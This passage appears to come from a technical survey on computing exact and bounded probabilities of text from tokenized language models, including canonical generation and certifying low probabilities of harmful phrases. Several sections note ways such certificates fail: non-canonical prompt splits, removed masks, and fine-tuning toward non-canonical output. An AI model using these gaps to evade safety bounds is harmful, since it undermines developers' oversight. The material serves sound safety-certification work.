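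| Sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| [ca] | 0.0004 | 0.00040 |
| [cab] | 0.0010 | 0.00100 |
| [c, a] | 0.002 × 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| [c, ab] | 0.002 × 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| Sum | | 0.00146 |

The token [ca] accounts for only 27 percent of the probability that a response begins with "ca".

### Turning a token model into a character model

The probability that a particular character c comes next is the ratio of two prefix probabilities:

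$$\vec{P}(c \mid x) = \frac{\vec{P}(xc)}{\vec{P}(x)}$$

The probability that a response begins with "cab" is 0.001062, because no token in this vocabulary runs past the end of "cab". If a response begins with "ca", the next character is therefore b with a probability of 0.001062/0.00146, or about 73 percent, whereas the model gives b a probability of only 5 percent after the token [ca]. If a response begins with x, the probability that it ends there is the string probability of x divided by its prefix probability. Calculating these ratios for every possible text turns the token model into a character model that generates the same texts with the same probabilities.

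To find a covering, a program reads x one character at a time and keeps a list of token sequences with their probabilities:

1. Start with an empty sequence, which has a probability of 1.
2. For each new character, look at every sequence on the list. If its text already extends this far, keep it only if it has the right character in this position.
3. If its text stops just before this position, run the model on it and replace it with every sequence that adds one token starting with the right character. Multiply its probability by that of the new token.
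4. After the last character, add up the probabilities on the list.

The program can use bytes instead of characters. To predict the next character, it extends the token sequences that stop exactly at the end of x, groups all the sequences by the character that follows x, and adds up the probabilities in each group.

The list can grow exponentially with the length of the text. "Hello, world" has 78 tokenizations under GPT-2, while the covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members. Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search, keeping only the K most probable groups of sequences after each character. The sequences in a group differ only in their last token, which runs past the current position.

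In the first version of their paper, Vieira and colleagues reported an error of less than 0.00021 excess bits per character on Llama 3.1 8B, at 46.3 characters per second. Over 1,000 characters, an error of that size would add up to 0.21 bits, or a factor of about 1.16 in the probability. The current version measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions for the next byte and those of a search with K = 128. A distance of zero means identical predictions. These are some of the results for the same model:

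| K | Average distance per byte | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00016 | 36.0 |
| 8 | 0.00004 | 26.7 |
| 32 | 0.00003 | 11.4 |
| 128 | (reference) | 3.0 |

A small beam is accurate here because these models put most of the probability on a few tokenizations. The figures are averages over 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, and the reference they are compared against is also a beam search, so they don't bound the error for a particular rare phrase. Vieira and colleagues expect that models trained on randomly varied tokenizations would need a much larger beam.

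### Faster methods that keep only canonical sequences

A covering becomes much smaller if it includes only canonical sequences. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that searches for these sequences backwards, considering each position where the last token could start. The tokens before that position must be the canonical encoding of the text before it, so there is only one candidate for them. The algorithm then tries every last token that begins with the remaining text and keeps those that pass the round-trip test. The number of model runs is at most the length of the text times the length of the longest token, and usually far lower.

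Hayase and colleagues reduce the computation further with a system called ByteSampler. Under BPE, later text can change the canonical encoding of earlier text only within a limited distance of where the later text begins. All canonical sequences in the covering therefore share tokens until shortly before the end of the text, where they branch. The model can score the shared tokens once and then score the few branches.

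To compare costs, they took random 100-character passages and counted how many tokens the model had to process for each:

| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Canonical sequence only | 23.5 |
| ByteSampler | 24.2 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing earlier computation | 25.6 |
| Phan and colleagues, without reuse | 73.0 |
| Full covering | 2.1 × 10³⁰ |

Generating text one byte at a time is slower than generating it token by token, because the model has to run for every byte. On Llama 3.1 8B, ByteSampler took 13.7 seconds to generate 512 bytes this way, compared with 2.85 seconds for ordinary generation. Correcting only the boundary after the prompt and then sampling tokens as usual added no measurable time.

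Both papers call their methods exact, but the methods are exact only if non-canonical sequences have a probability of zero. Hayase and colleagues state this limitation. In the "kill" example, the canonical covering contains [kill], [killing] and [killer], whose probabilities add up to 0.0041, or 98.8 percent of the true value. This total includes responses that become non-canonical later, such as one that begins with [kill, ing], because the sequence is still canonical at the end of "kill".

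The evidence on how much these methods leave out is mixed. Hayase and colleagues compared ByteSampler with beam search on 10,000 passages of 100 bytes, using a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters. With a beam width K of three or more, both methods had the same average loss, 0.986 nats per byte, so leaving out non-canonical sequences made no visible difference. Beam search sometimes ran out of matching sequences and failed, on 25.6 percent of passages with K = 1 and still on 1.4 percent with K = 128.

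Vieira and colleagues found a large difference on their Wikipedia text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text took 0.66 bits per byte using only the canonical tokenization, but 0.53 when beam search included other sequences. Over 4,000 bytes, the difference is about 500 bits. They attribute it partly to the model often assigning a non-canonical tokenization a higher probability than the canonical one. The dataset's unusual formatting, including spaces around punctuation, may be part of the reason. A developer who uses a canonical-only method should check it on text formatted like the responses the claim covers.

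The two methods also support different tokenizers. The method of Phan and colleagues works with the type used by Llama 2 and Mistral, and ByteSampler works with the type used by Llama 3, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. According to Hayase and colleagues, neither supports Gemma's tokenizer.

### Which results are sound bounds

As with the tokenizations of a complete text, a sum over part of a covering is a sound lower bound. Beam search and both canonical-only methods therefore give lower bounds, provided they use the model's original probabilities. Phan and colleagues suggest setting the probabilities of non-canonical tokens to zero and rescaling the rest, which they prove never makes the model's predictions worse for canonical text. But rescaling raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, so the sum may exceed the original model's true value.

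Predictions for the next character are only estimates. Each is a ratio, and if both its numerator and its denominator are too low, the ratio can err in either direction. A sound bound needs limits on both sides. If L and U are lower and upper bounds on the prefix probabilities, then

$$\frac{L(xc)}{U(x)} \le \vec{P}(c \mid x) \le \frac{U(xc)}{L(x)}$$

The interval method for a complete text also gives upper bounds here, except that a sequence is finished as soon as its text reaches or passes the end of the phrase, and the factor for ending is omitted. For "ca", the first model run gives the finished sequences [ca] and [cab], with a total probability of 0.0014, and the unfinished sequence [c], with a probability of 0.002. The prefix probability is therefore between 0.0014 and 0.0034. A second run, on [c], gives the exact value of 0.00146.

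Beam search and the canonical-only methods can produce the same kind of interval if the upper bound includes the probability of every matching sequence they drop.

All these calculations must account for the sampling settings. Hayase and colleagues point out that applying a temperature or a limit on the number of candidates to bytes gives different results from applying it to tokens. If the deployed system samples tokens at a temperature of 0.7, the program must adjust the token probabilities before adding up the probabilities of the sequences in the covering.

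Some related methods use random samples, so they give only estimates. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several models byte by byte, so the models can have different tokenizers. It extends many partial responses at once, reweights them and copies the most promising. The result approaches the correct distribution as the number of partial responses grows, but a finite run has no guaranteed bound on its error.

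### Phrases anywhere in a response

A phrase in the middle of a response can start inside one token and end inside another. The model may write "skilled" as [ski, lled], for example, which contains "kill" although neither token does. (Whether "skilled" should count is a separate question about the event.) A program can detect the phrase by reading the decoded text with an automaton, a simple machine that remembers only its current state. For "kill", the state is the number of characters matched so far:

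| Matched so far | Next is k | Next is i | Next is l | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (k) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (ki) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (kil) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 (kill) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The token [ski] takes the automaton from state 0 to state 2, and [lled] takes it from there to state 4, where it stays. The result depends only on the characters, so every tokenization of a response gets the same label. The program can compute in advance where each token leads from each state. A larger automaton, called an Aho–Corasick automaton, can search for many phrases at once. Hayase and colleagues use an Aho–Corasick-style automaton to find special strings that a tokenizer must recognize before it runs BPE.

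The automaton identifies the event but doesn't calculate its probability. The program can't merge partial responses that are in the same state, because the model may continue them differently, so it has to explore the tree of possible responses, as BEAVER does. Let A be the total probability of the partial responses that already contain the phrase, and N the total for complete responses that don't. Then

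$$A \le P(\text{contains}) \le 1 - N$$

Both bounds are sound. The lower bound can be useful after a short search, because the full probability of a partial response counts toward it as soon as the phrase appears. A small upper bound is much harder to get. To prove that a phrase occurs in fewer than one in a billion responses, the program would have to find complete responses without the phrase whose total probability exceeds 99.9999999 percent. This is realistic only if the responses are very short or very predictable.

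For longer responses, a developer can usually only estimate the probability. Ordinary sampling works but needs billions of responses for an event this rare. A more efficient method uses the model's next-token probabilities. At each step of a sampled response, the program adds to a running total the combined probability of all tokens that would complete the phrase, and it stops if the phrase appears. The average total over many responses is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a response contains the phrase. If the combined probability is 10⁻⁸ at each of 300 steps, the response's total is 3 × 10⁻⁶ even though the phrase never appears.

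This estimate can still be far too low. If the phrase takes several tokens, the estimate stays at zero unless a sampled response includes all but the last of them in order, which may never happen. It can also be too low if the phrase is likely only after an unusual opening that no sampled response contains.

### Whole words and other transformed text

A developer may want to count the word "kill" but not "killing" or "skill". A response that starts with the letters "kill" begins with this word if a space or the end of the response comes next, but not if another letter does. The probability of the token [kill] can therefore overstate the probability of the word. The token has probability 0.0020, so if the next token starts with a letter 10 percent of the time, only 0.0018 counts toward the word. The non-canonical tokenizations in the earlier table can add at most 0.00004.

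Snæbjarnarson and colleagues have a general method for such cases, based on finite-state transducers, which are automata that write output as they read input. A transducer can, for example, convert text to lower case or mark where words end. The method finds the probability that a language model's output, once transformed, begins with a chosen string y.

Their example is a transducer that replaces "bad" with "ungood" and copies everything else. For the output to begin with "ba", the original text must begin with "ba", but its next letter can't be d. The prefix probability of "ba" in the original text would therefore be too high. The correct total adds the prefix probabilities of "baa", "bab" and every other continuation except "bad", and then the probability that the text is exactly "ba". In general,

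$$\vec{P}_{\text{out}}(y) = \sum_{x \in Q(y)} \vec{p}(x) + \sum_{x \in R(y)} p(x)$$

The quotient, Q(y), contains the shortest original texts after which any continuation still gives an output that begins with y. The remainder, R(y), contains texts that are counted only when nothing follows them. A covering is the special case in which the transducer turns tokens into characters. The remainder is then empty because later tokens cannot change the characters already written.

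For the word "kill" at the start of a response, the quotient contains every text made of "kill" and one non-letter character, and the remainder contains only "kill" itself. The program adds the probabilities of the coverings of the texts in the quotient and the tokenizations of the text in the remainder to get the probability that a response begins with the word.

The same framework can describe a phrase anywhere in a response, using a transducer that writes a single mark when the phrase first appears. But if responses can be any length, the phrase can follow infinitely many openings, so the quotient is infinite and no program can finish the sum. A program can still calculate sound lower and upper bounds, as with the automaton.

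## Restricting a model to canonical output

A developer can avoid adding up the probabilities of a text's different tokenizations by restricting the sampler, the program that picks tokens using the model's probabilities. If the sampler can produce only canonical sequences, each text has one possible token sequence, and that sequence's probability under the restricted sampler is the text's string probability. Chatzi and colleagues call this canonical generation. But restricting the sampler changes how probable each text is, so a bound calculated for the ordinary sampler may not hold for the restricted one.

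### Global conditioning and local masking

Global conditioning discards complete responses that are non-canonical. Vieira and colleagues define the resulting distribution, g, by dividing the probability of every canonical sequence by the canonicality rate, Z:

$$g(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/Z & \text{if } v \text{ is canonical} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every canonical sequence becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/Z, so the ratios between sequences' probabilities stay the same. No other distribution over the canonical sequences preserves all of these ratios.

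To sample from g, a program generates a response as usual, runs the round-trip test, and starts over if the response fails. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about 2.6 for unprompted samples from Llama 3.1 8B, where Z is 0.38. The method can be impractical for long responses. With one independent slip per 1,000 tokens, a canonical response of 10,000 tokens would take about 22,000 attempts.

Choosing tokens from g one at a time would avoid the wasted attempts, but the program would need to compute, for each candidate token, the probability that the rest of the response will be canonical. That means summing over every possible continuation. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about forcing output to follow a grammar.

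Local masking is a cheaper approximation. At each step, the program removes the tokens that would make the sequence non-canonical and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. If aᵢ is the total probability of the options that remain at step i, including the option to end, a canonical sequence of m tokens has the probability

$$\ell(v) = \frac{p(v)}{w(v)}, \qquad w(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{m+1} a_i$$

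The divisor w(v) varies from one sequence to another, so masking changes their relative probabilities. Vieira and colleagues call this change warping.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Suppose a model with the "cab" vocabulary can output only four token sequences. Its first token is c with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.3 and cab with probability 0.2. The response ends after b or cab. After c, it ends with one more token, which is ab with probability 0.8 or b with probability 0.2. The sequence [c, ab] is non-canonical because the tokenizer encodes "cab" as [cab]. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so Z is 0.6.

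| Text | Canonical score | String probability | Global conditioning | Local masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cb | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| cab | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Under the ordinary sampler, "b" is three times as probable as "cb", and global conditioning keeps that ratio. Local masking makes "cb" the most probable text, because half of all responses start with the token c and the mask then allows only b. Global conditioning would discard most of these responses and start again, whereas masking makes all of them continue with b.

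Other kinds of constraint can cause even larger distortions. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five binary digits, and a grammar allows 17 of them. Each allowed string should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 probability 1/2 because it is the only allowed string that starts with 0.

Requiring canonical output usually changes a model's probabilities less than requiring a particular format does. A model trained on canonical text normally gives nearly all of the probability to tokens that keep the output canonical, so masking the others changes little at each step. By contrast, in a toy example of formatted output from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the tokens the format allowed never had more than 53 percent of the probability and at first had almost none.

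A program can also correct the distortion. It draws many responses with local masking, gives each the weight w(v), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, 100 masked samples would contain on average 50 copies of "cb", 30 of "b" and 20 of "cab". Each copy of "cb" has a weight of 0.2 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the total weights are 10, 30 and 20, in the same proportions as under global conditioning. The correction is approximate for any finite number of samples and improves as the number grows.

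### Testing neighbouring tokens

Masking requires a fast way to tell whether a new token keeps the sequence canonical. If each token in a BPE vocabulary is the canonical encoding of its own text, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical. Vieira and colleagues prove this, and Hayase and colleagues credit the result to a 2025 article by van Antwerpen and Neubeck.

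The rule holds because BPE never undoes a merge. If the encoder merges characters across the boundary between two tokens, that boundary can't appear in the canonical sequence. If it merges nothing across any boundary, it effectively encodes each token's text separately and returns the same tokens. The program therefore only has to compare each new token with the one before it.

The program can also check a pair without encoding it again, because the merge rules show which smaller pieces make up each token. It looks at the pieces along the right edge of the first token and the left edge of the second, and checks whether an earlier rule would have joined a piece from one side to a piece from the other before they became part of the larger tokens. [Rat, haus] fails because an early rule joins *t* and *h*. In the vocabulary with four merges, [low, er·] passes because no rule joins an edge piece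 of the first token ("low" or "w") to an edge piece of the second ("er·" or "e").

The time each check takes depends on the tokenizer, not on the length of the response. A complete table of permitted token pairs would be impractically large, since GPT-2 alone has nearly 2.5 billion.

Hayase and colleagues note that the rule fails for Unigram and WordPiece tokenizers. WordPiece always takes the longest token that fits. If its vocabulary is a, b, c and abc, the pairs [a, b] and [b, c] are both canonical, but [a, b, c] is not, because the encoder returns [abc]. BPE avoids this because it can build "abc" only by first making "ab" or "bc". For Unigram and WordPiece, the program can re-encode the whole partial response after each token.

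### Errors from pre-tokenizers

A pre-tokenizer can make the pair test wrong, because whether it splits the text between two tokens may depend on the surrounding text. For example, GPT-2's pre-tokenizer makes "'s" a separate piece in "OpenAI's system", but in "OpenAI Inc.'s system" it groups the apostrophe with the full stop and leaves the "s" by itself.

Vieira and colleagues compiled their list of exceptions from pairs that the test wrongly rejected in canonical text. The exceptions apply everywhere, so the test also accepts these pairs in contexts where they are non-canonical. A full solution would model the pre-tokenizer as well as BPE, but they leave that to future work.

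They are most concerned about rejecting canonical pairs, which makes some texts impossible to generate. For a probability bound, wrongly accepting a non-canonical pair is more dangerous because it gives a text a second possible token sequence. The score of the canonical sequence is then again only part of the string probability.

A developer can catch these errors by running the full round-trip test on each finished response. If the system returns an error message when a response fails, no other text becomes more probable. If it retries until a response passes, the probability of every text that passes rises, because it is divided by the pass rate.

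To make the response canonical, the program should test only the response. If it also compares the response's first token with the prompt's last one, it will block "line" after a prompt that ends in "pipe".

### The Gumbel-Max sampler

A simple implementation of masking checks every token in the vocabulary at every step, which means about 128,000 checks per token for Llama 3. Chatzi and colleagues avoid most of them with the Gumbel-Max trick, a standard way to sample by adding random noise:

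1. For each token t, draw a random number Uₜ between 0 and 1 and calculate the noise −ln(−ln Uₜ).
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability.
3. Rank the tokens by the result.
4. Go down the list and choose the first token that keeps the response canonical.

Without the canonicality check, always choosing the top token would reproduce the model's ordinary probabilities. Skipping forbidden tokens gives exactly the same distribution as removing them and rescaling the rest. If the permitted tokens have total probability a, the program makes fewer than 1/a checks on average. With 99.5 percent of the probability on permitted tokens, it rarely needs a second check.

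The sampler is fast because it never computes *a*, but calculating a response's probability under masking requires *a*. To score a particular text, a developer still has to check the whole vocabulary at each position. Vieira and colleagues note that these checks can run in parallel.

### Why conditioning brings the model closer to its training data

Vieira and colleagues prove that global conditioning always improves the model by one measure. Let p* be the true distribution of the token sequences used in training, and suppose that all of these sequences are canonical. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from p*:

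$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p) = \sum_v p^*(v) \log_2 \frac{p^*(v)}{p(v)}$$

Only canonical sequences contribute to this sum, because p* is zero for all others. For each canonical sequence, g(v) = p(v)/Z, so replacing p with g adds log₂ Z to the logarithm. The values of p* add up to 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| g) = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p) + \log_2 Z$$

The divergence falls by −log₂ Z, which is never negative because Z is at most 1. A model with a canonicality rate of one half improves by 1 bit, whatever its divergence was before. Local masking can't increase the divergence either, and reduces it by the average of −log₂ w(v) over the training distribution.

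The assumption fails for models trained on varied tokenizations. Chatzi and colleagues also point out that the result concerns token sequences and doesn't guarantee an improvement for text. For example, suppose the true probabilities of "cb", "b" and "cab" in the four-response example are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The ordinary model already produces these texts at these rates, although it usually writes "cab" in noncanonical tokens. Global conditioning reduces the divergence over token sequences from 0.95 to 0.21 bits, but raises the divergence over texts from zero to 0.21 bits.

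### Effects on log-loss

Vieira and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia passages and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table shows how many bits each method cut from the average log-loss of a passage. The global figures are the gains used earlier to calculate the values of Z, and they differ between the datasets only by rounding.

| Model | Global, both datasets | Local, Penn Treebank | Local, Wikipedia |
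|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9 to 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Global conditioning was better than local masking for every model on the Penn Treebank, but on Wikipedia local masking was better for every model except GPT-2 medium. Masking helps only at points in the text where the model gives probability to forbidden tokens, and the unusual spacing and line breaks in the Wikipedia passages probably create many such points.

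The reductions are all at most about 1 percent of the loss, but they matter more for a probability bound. A 2.4-bit reduction means masking raised the canonical score of a typical Wikipedia passage about fivefold. On the Penn Treebank, masking barely changed the same model's scores.

Vieira and colleagues also built the mask into the model and trained it further. An ordinary model uses some of its capacity to learn which sequences are canonical, and they reasoned that the mask would free that capacity for other things. In tests with GPT-2 small and medium, the benefit was slight. For GPT-2 medium on the Penn Treebank, further training reduced the loss from about 195 bits to 128.6 without the mask and 128.3 with it. The difference was never more than 0.3 bits, and in one test it slightly favoured the model without the mask. Vieira and colleagues suggest that training a masked model from scratch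 might help more.

### Effects on task performance and speed

Log-loss doesn't show whether the restricted model writes equally good responses. Chatzi and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same random noise for ordinary and canonical generation. The two then produce identical responses until ordinary generation selects a non-canonical token. For each affected response, the researchers sampled ten continuations from that point with each method and compared them. These are the results for German, with the ordinary score first and the canonical one second:

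| Task | Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Quality score | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| Spell-checking | Closeness to the original spelling | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | Similarity in meaning | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.63 / 0.62 |

Most of the differences are within the margin of error, but nearly all are slight losses. Chatzi and colleagues attribute these losses to masking, which sometimes forces the model to choose an improbable continuation. A model that has begun a word with the wrong token may have to write a different word, just as the model in the earlier example writes "cb" when it would usually have finished "cab".

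The largest drop was in Portuguese spell-checking, where Llama's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72. Only 11.9 percent of its responses to that task were non-canonical, so the average loss over all responses would be about 0.01. Canonical generation was about as fast as ordinary generation, taking 0.018 to 0.023 seconds per token in the translation, spell-checking and rephrasing tests, compared with 0.018 to 0.022.

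*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) reports an even smaller effect when a model selects an answer from a fixed list. In all 400 tests, Qwen3-8B produced the same token sequence with and without a canonical-only restriction. These tests are weak evidence about rare outputs because the model always took the most probable permitted token, so they do not measure small probabilities.

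The same paper notes that Outlines, XGrammar and LLGuidance, three tools for controlling the format of a model's output, do not enforce canonical tokens. A developer who uses one of them has to add the restriction separately.

### What happens to a probability bound

A bound proved for the ordinary sampler does not carry over unchanged. If s(x) is the canonical share of a text x, its probability under global conditioning is

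$$P_g(x) = \frac{p(\tau(x))}{Z} = P(x) \cdot \frac{s(x)}{Z}$$

Global conditioning makes a text more probable if its canonical share is above Z, and less probable if it is below. For example, a text with a canonical score of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a canonical share of 99 percent has a string probability below one in a billion. If Z is 0.38, global conditioning raises that probability to 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the one-in-a-billion bound no longer holds.

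Dividing the old bound by Z repairs it. For any set of texts E,

$$P_g(E) \le \frac{P(E)}{Z}$$

In the same way, a ratio bound of k bits becomes k + log₂(1/Z) bits. Both corrections need a lower limit on Z for the same prompt and sampling settings, which sampling can provide with a stated confidence. For example, the 2,048 canonical responses from Qwen3-8B put Z above 0.998 under those conditions, so the old bound would rise by at most 0.2 percent.

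With local masking, each text has its own factor, 1/w(x). Scoring the canonical sequence once gives the next-token probabilities at every position, and the canonicality checks identify which ones to remove. If the checks are correct, this gives the exact string probability under the masked sampler without estimating Z or summing over tokenizations.

Masking forbidden tokens multiplies a text's probability by a factor that can grow with the text's length. If forbidden tokens hold 0.5 percent of the probability at each of 1,000 steps, masking makes the sequence about 150 times more probable. For a set of texts, the developer needs an upper limit on this factor that holds for every text in the set.

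Neither method lowers the probability of a canonical sequence, so the ordinary canonical score is still a lower bound on the text's probability. A lower bound that also counts non-canonical tokenizations may exceed the text's probability, because the restricted sampler can't produce them.

Local masking also simplifies calculations for phrases at the start of a response. Methods that include only canonical sequences in a covering become exact if they use the masked sampler's rescaled probabilities and apply masking, temperature and limits on the number of candidate tokens in the same order as the deployed system. For example, keeping the 40 most probable tokens and then masking gives different probabilities from masking first.

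These guarantees apply only when the model runs with the restricted sampler. A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce this. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model with an ordinary sampler or delete a mask in the model's code. People can also retrain public weights, and *FragToken* (2026) describes fine-tuning that makes a model persistently produce non-canonical output on ordinary prompts. A developer who releases the weights therefore needs a bound for unrestricted sampling too, and even that bound applies only to the original weights.

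### Rare spellings and unusual input

Vieira and colleagues warn that the restriction may make models less robust to rare, noisy or adversarial input. They expect the greatest loss of robustness on rare and unconventional spellings, because models tend to spread their probability over several tokenizations.

Under global conditioning with a Z of 0.38, a text with the same canonical share as "Hypnopaturist", 0.0004, would become about 950 times less probable. This would help the developer's claim if the text were harmful, but the same thing could happen to an uncommon surname or the name of a medicine. Such words each still have one permitted token sequence, so the restricted model can produce them. The model can't produce text that a normalizer would rewrite, because that text has no canonical tokenization.

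Nobody appears to have tested how well restricted models write rare words. Vieira and colleagues call for such a study. Chatzi and colleagues tested models on ordinary Wikipedia text and school mathematics. A developer considering canonical generation could ask the model to repeat a list of unusual names with and without the restriction, and count the spelling mistakes.

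## When the prompt's text arrives as different tokens

A language model computes its output probabilities from the prompt's tokens, so two tokenizations of one prompt can give the same response different probabilities. If u is the token sequence of the prompt and E is an event such as a harmful response, a bound on the probability of E is a bound on

$$P(E \mid u)$$

for that sequence alone. BEAVER's bounds, for example, hold only for the tokenized prompt from which the search started. A certificate for a prompt's canonical tokens does not cover the same text split in another way.

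The probability of a response's text is the sum of the probabilities of its tokenizations, since each is a different way to produce that text. Summing doesn't help with prompts, because each tokenization of a prompt is a different input with its own complete set of output probabilities. A developer can average over the prompt's tokenizations or look for the worst one, but first has to know which of them can reach the model.

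### Who can choose the prompt's tokens

Anyone who runs a model from its published weights can choose the input tokens. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, accepts a list of token numbers instead of text, according to its *LLM Inputs* documentation. Some hosted services offer the same option. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes an interface that accepts arrays of tokens and lists three older models for it. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* and the documentation of Cerebras, another hosting company, describe similar interfaces.

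Other interfaces, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Create a Message*, accept only text and images. The provider encodes the text, so the user can't choose how to split it into tokens. The user can change the wording, but that makes a different prompt, which a certificate for a single prompt doesn't cover.

Unusual tokens can also reach a model by accident. If an agent's software returns the model's earlier responses as their original tokens, any non-canonical stretch becomes part of the next prompt. LMSYS (2026) describes a different problem that arises when the software encodes the whole conversation again on every call. The chat template that rebuilds the prompt may trim white space or rearrange the model's reasoning, so a message's tokens can depend on when the software processes it and on the messages around it.

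A certificate should therefore record the exact tokens of the full prompt, including the system prompt and the template's markers. vLLM can now return the prompt's tokens with the response, as vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains. A developer can compare these with the recorded tokens to check whether the certificate covers a prompt in live use.

### How well models handle unusual splits

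Most instruction-tuned models still answer questions fairly well when the prompt arrives in unusual tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three such models on 20 benchmarks with two kinds of split. For a random split, they drew uniformly from all tokenizations that divide the canonical tokens further. For a character-level split, they gave every character its own token. The table shows the average percentage of its ordinary performance that each model kept:

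| Model | Random split | Character-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

Performance generally fell further as the splits became finer. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With random splits, Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing on one benchmark but lost 16.8 percentage points on another, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to.

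A few tasks became easier. When the researchers grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of from the left, Llama's accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. An unusual split can therefore make a particular response more probable, rather than weakening every response.

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did much worse. After character-level prompts, at most 32 percent of the words they wrote were on a list of common English words. Zheng and colleagues traced most of the improvement in instruction-tuned models to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and responses. The improvement depended on the template that separates requests from responses. A small Llama model scored 0.79 on the same spelling measure after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0.07 when the researchers removed the template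 from the training data.

The base model had trouble even though it could recognize the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated a word given in unusual tokens 90.8 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 92.0 percent of the time. But neither did much better than chance at distinguishing such a word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions treat the prompt as badly spelled, and that the base model continues in the same style while the tuned model replies in normal English.

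They also observed that the models wrote their responses in canonical tokens even after a non-canonical prompt. This suggests such a prompt need not increase the probability mass that a canonical score leaves out. A response that quotes the prompt could be an exception, since models tend to repeat non-canonical tokens they have already used.

### Partial symmetry between splits

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) say a model has segmentation symmetry if it is completely unaffected by how text is split into tokens. They tested OLMo 2 7B for this at successive points in its training by giving it programming problems in canonical and non-canonical tokens and comparing its internal activations at the last token of the prompt. The differences shrank during training in most layers but never disappeared, and in the final layer the average difference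 grew.

The remaining differences affect the output. Jain and colleagues drew k non-canonical splits of each problem and had the model always choose its most probable next token, so only the prompt's tokens could cause the answers to vary. The number of problems with at least one correct answer rose with k, and some splits led to correct answers that the canonical prompt had not produced. On easy problems, unusual splits could make the results worse.

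For a probability claim, differences on individual prompts matter more than average scores. Two ways of splitting text into tokens can have the same average accuracy on a benchmark and still produce very different results on a particular prompt. Benchmarks also can't detect small probabilities, so accuracy scores wouldn't show it if a different split raised the probability of a harmful response from one in ten billion to one in a million.

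### Uneven robustness across languages

The results for English do not carry over evenly to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks, splitting the whole prompt except for the system prompt and special markers. They drew random splits from all tokenizations, including those that move token boundaries. The table shows the average fall in performance as a percentage of the canonical score:

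| Model | Random split | Character-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

English and other widely used languages were generally more robust than languages such as Basque and Hungarian. Larger models did somewhat better. The drop on a set of mathematics problems was 21.1 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 16.2 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version.

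An unusual split usually makes the prompt longer, which could itself reduce accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test using only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical prompt. With splits up to 5 percent longer, accuracy still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian but barely changed in English, from 88.0 to 87.9 percent. So in Hungarian, the position of the token boundaries matters as well as the prompt's length. Testing unusual splits only in English gives a developer little evidence about prompts in other languages.

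### Why safety training may carry over less well

Models can read unusual splits partly because they rebuild words from the pieces. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters. For each character at each layer, they listed the five vocabulary tokens that best matched the activation. In the best layer, these lists included 51 to 97 percent of the question's canonical tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

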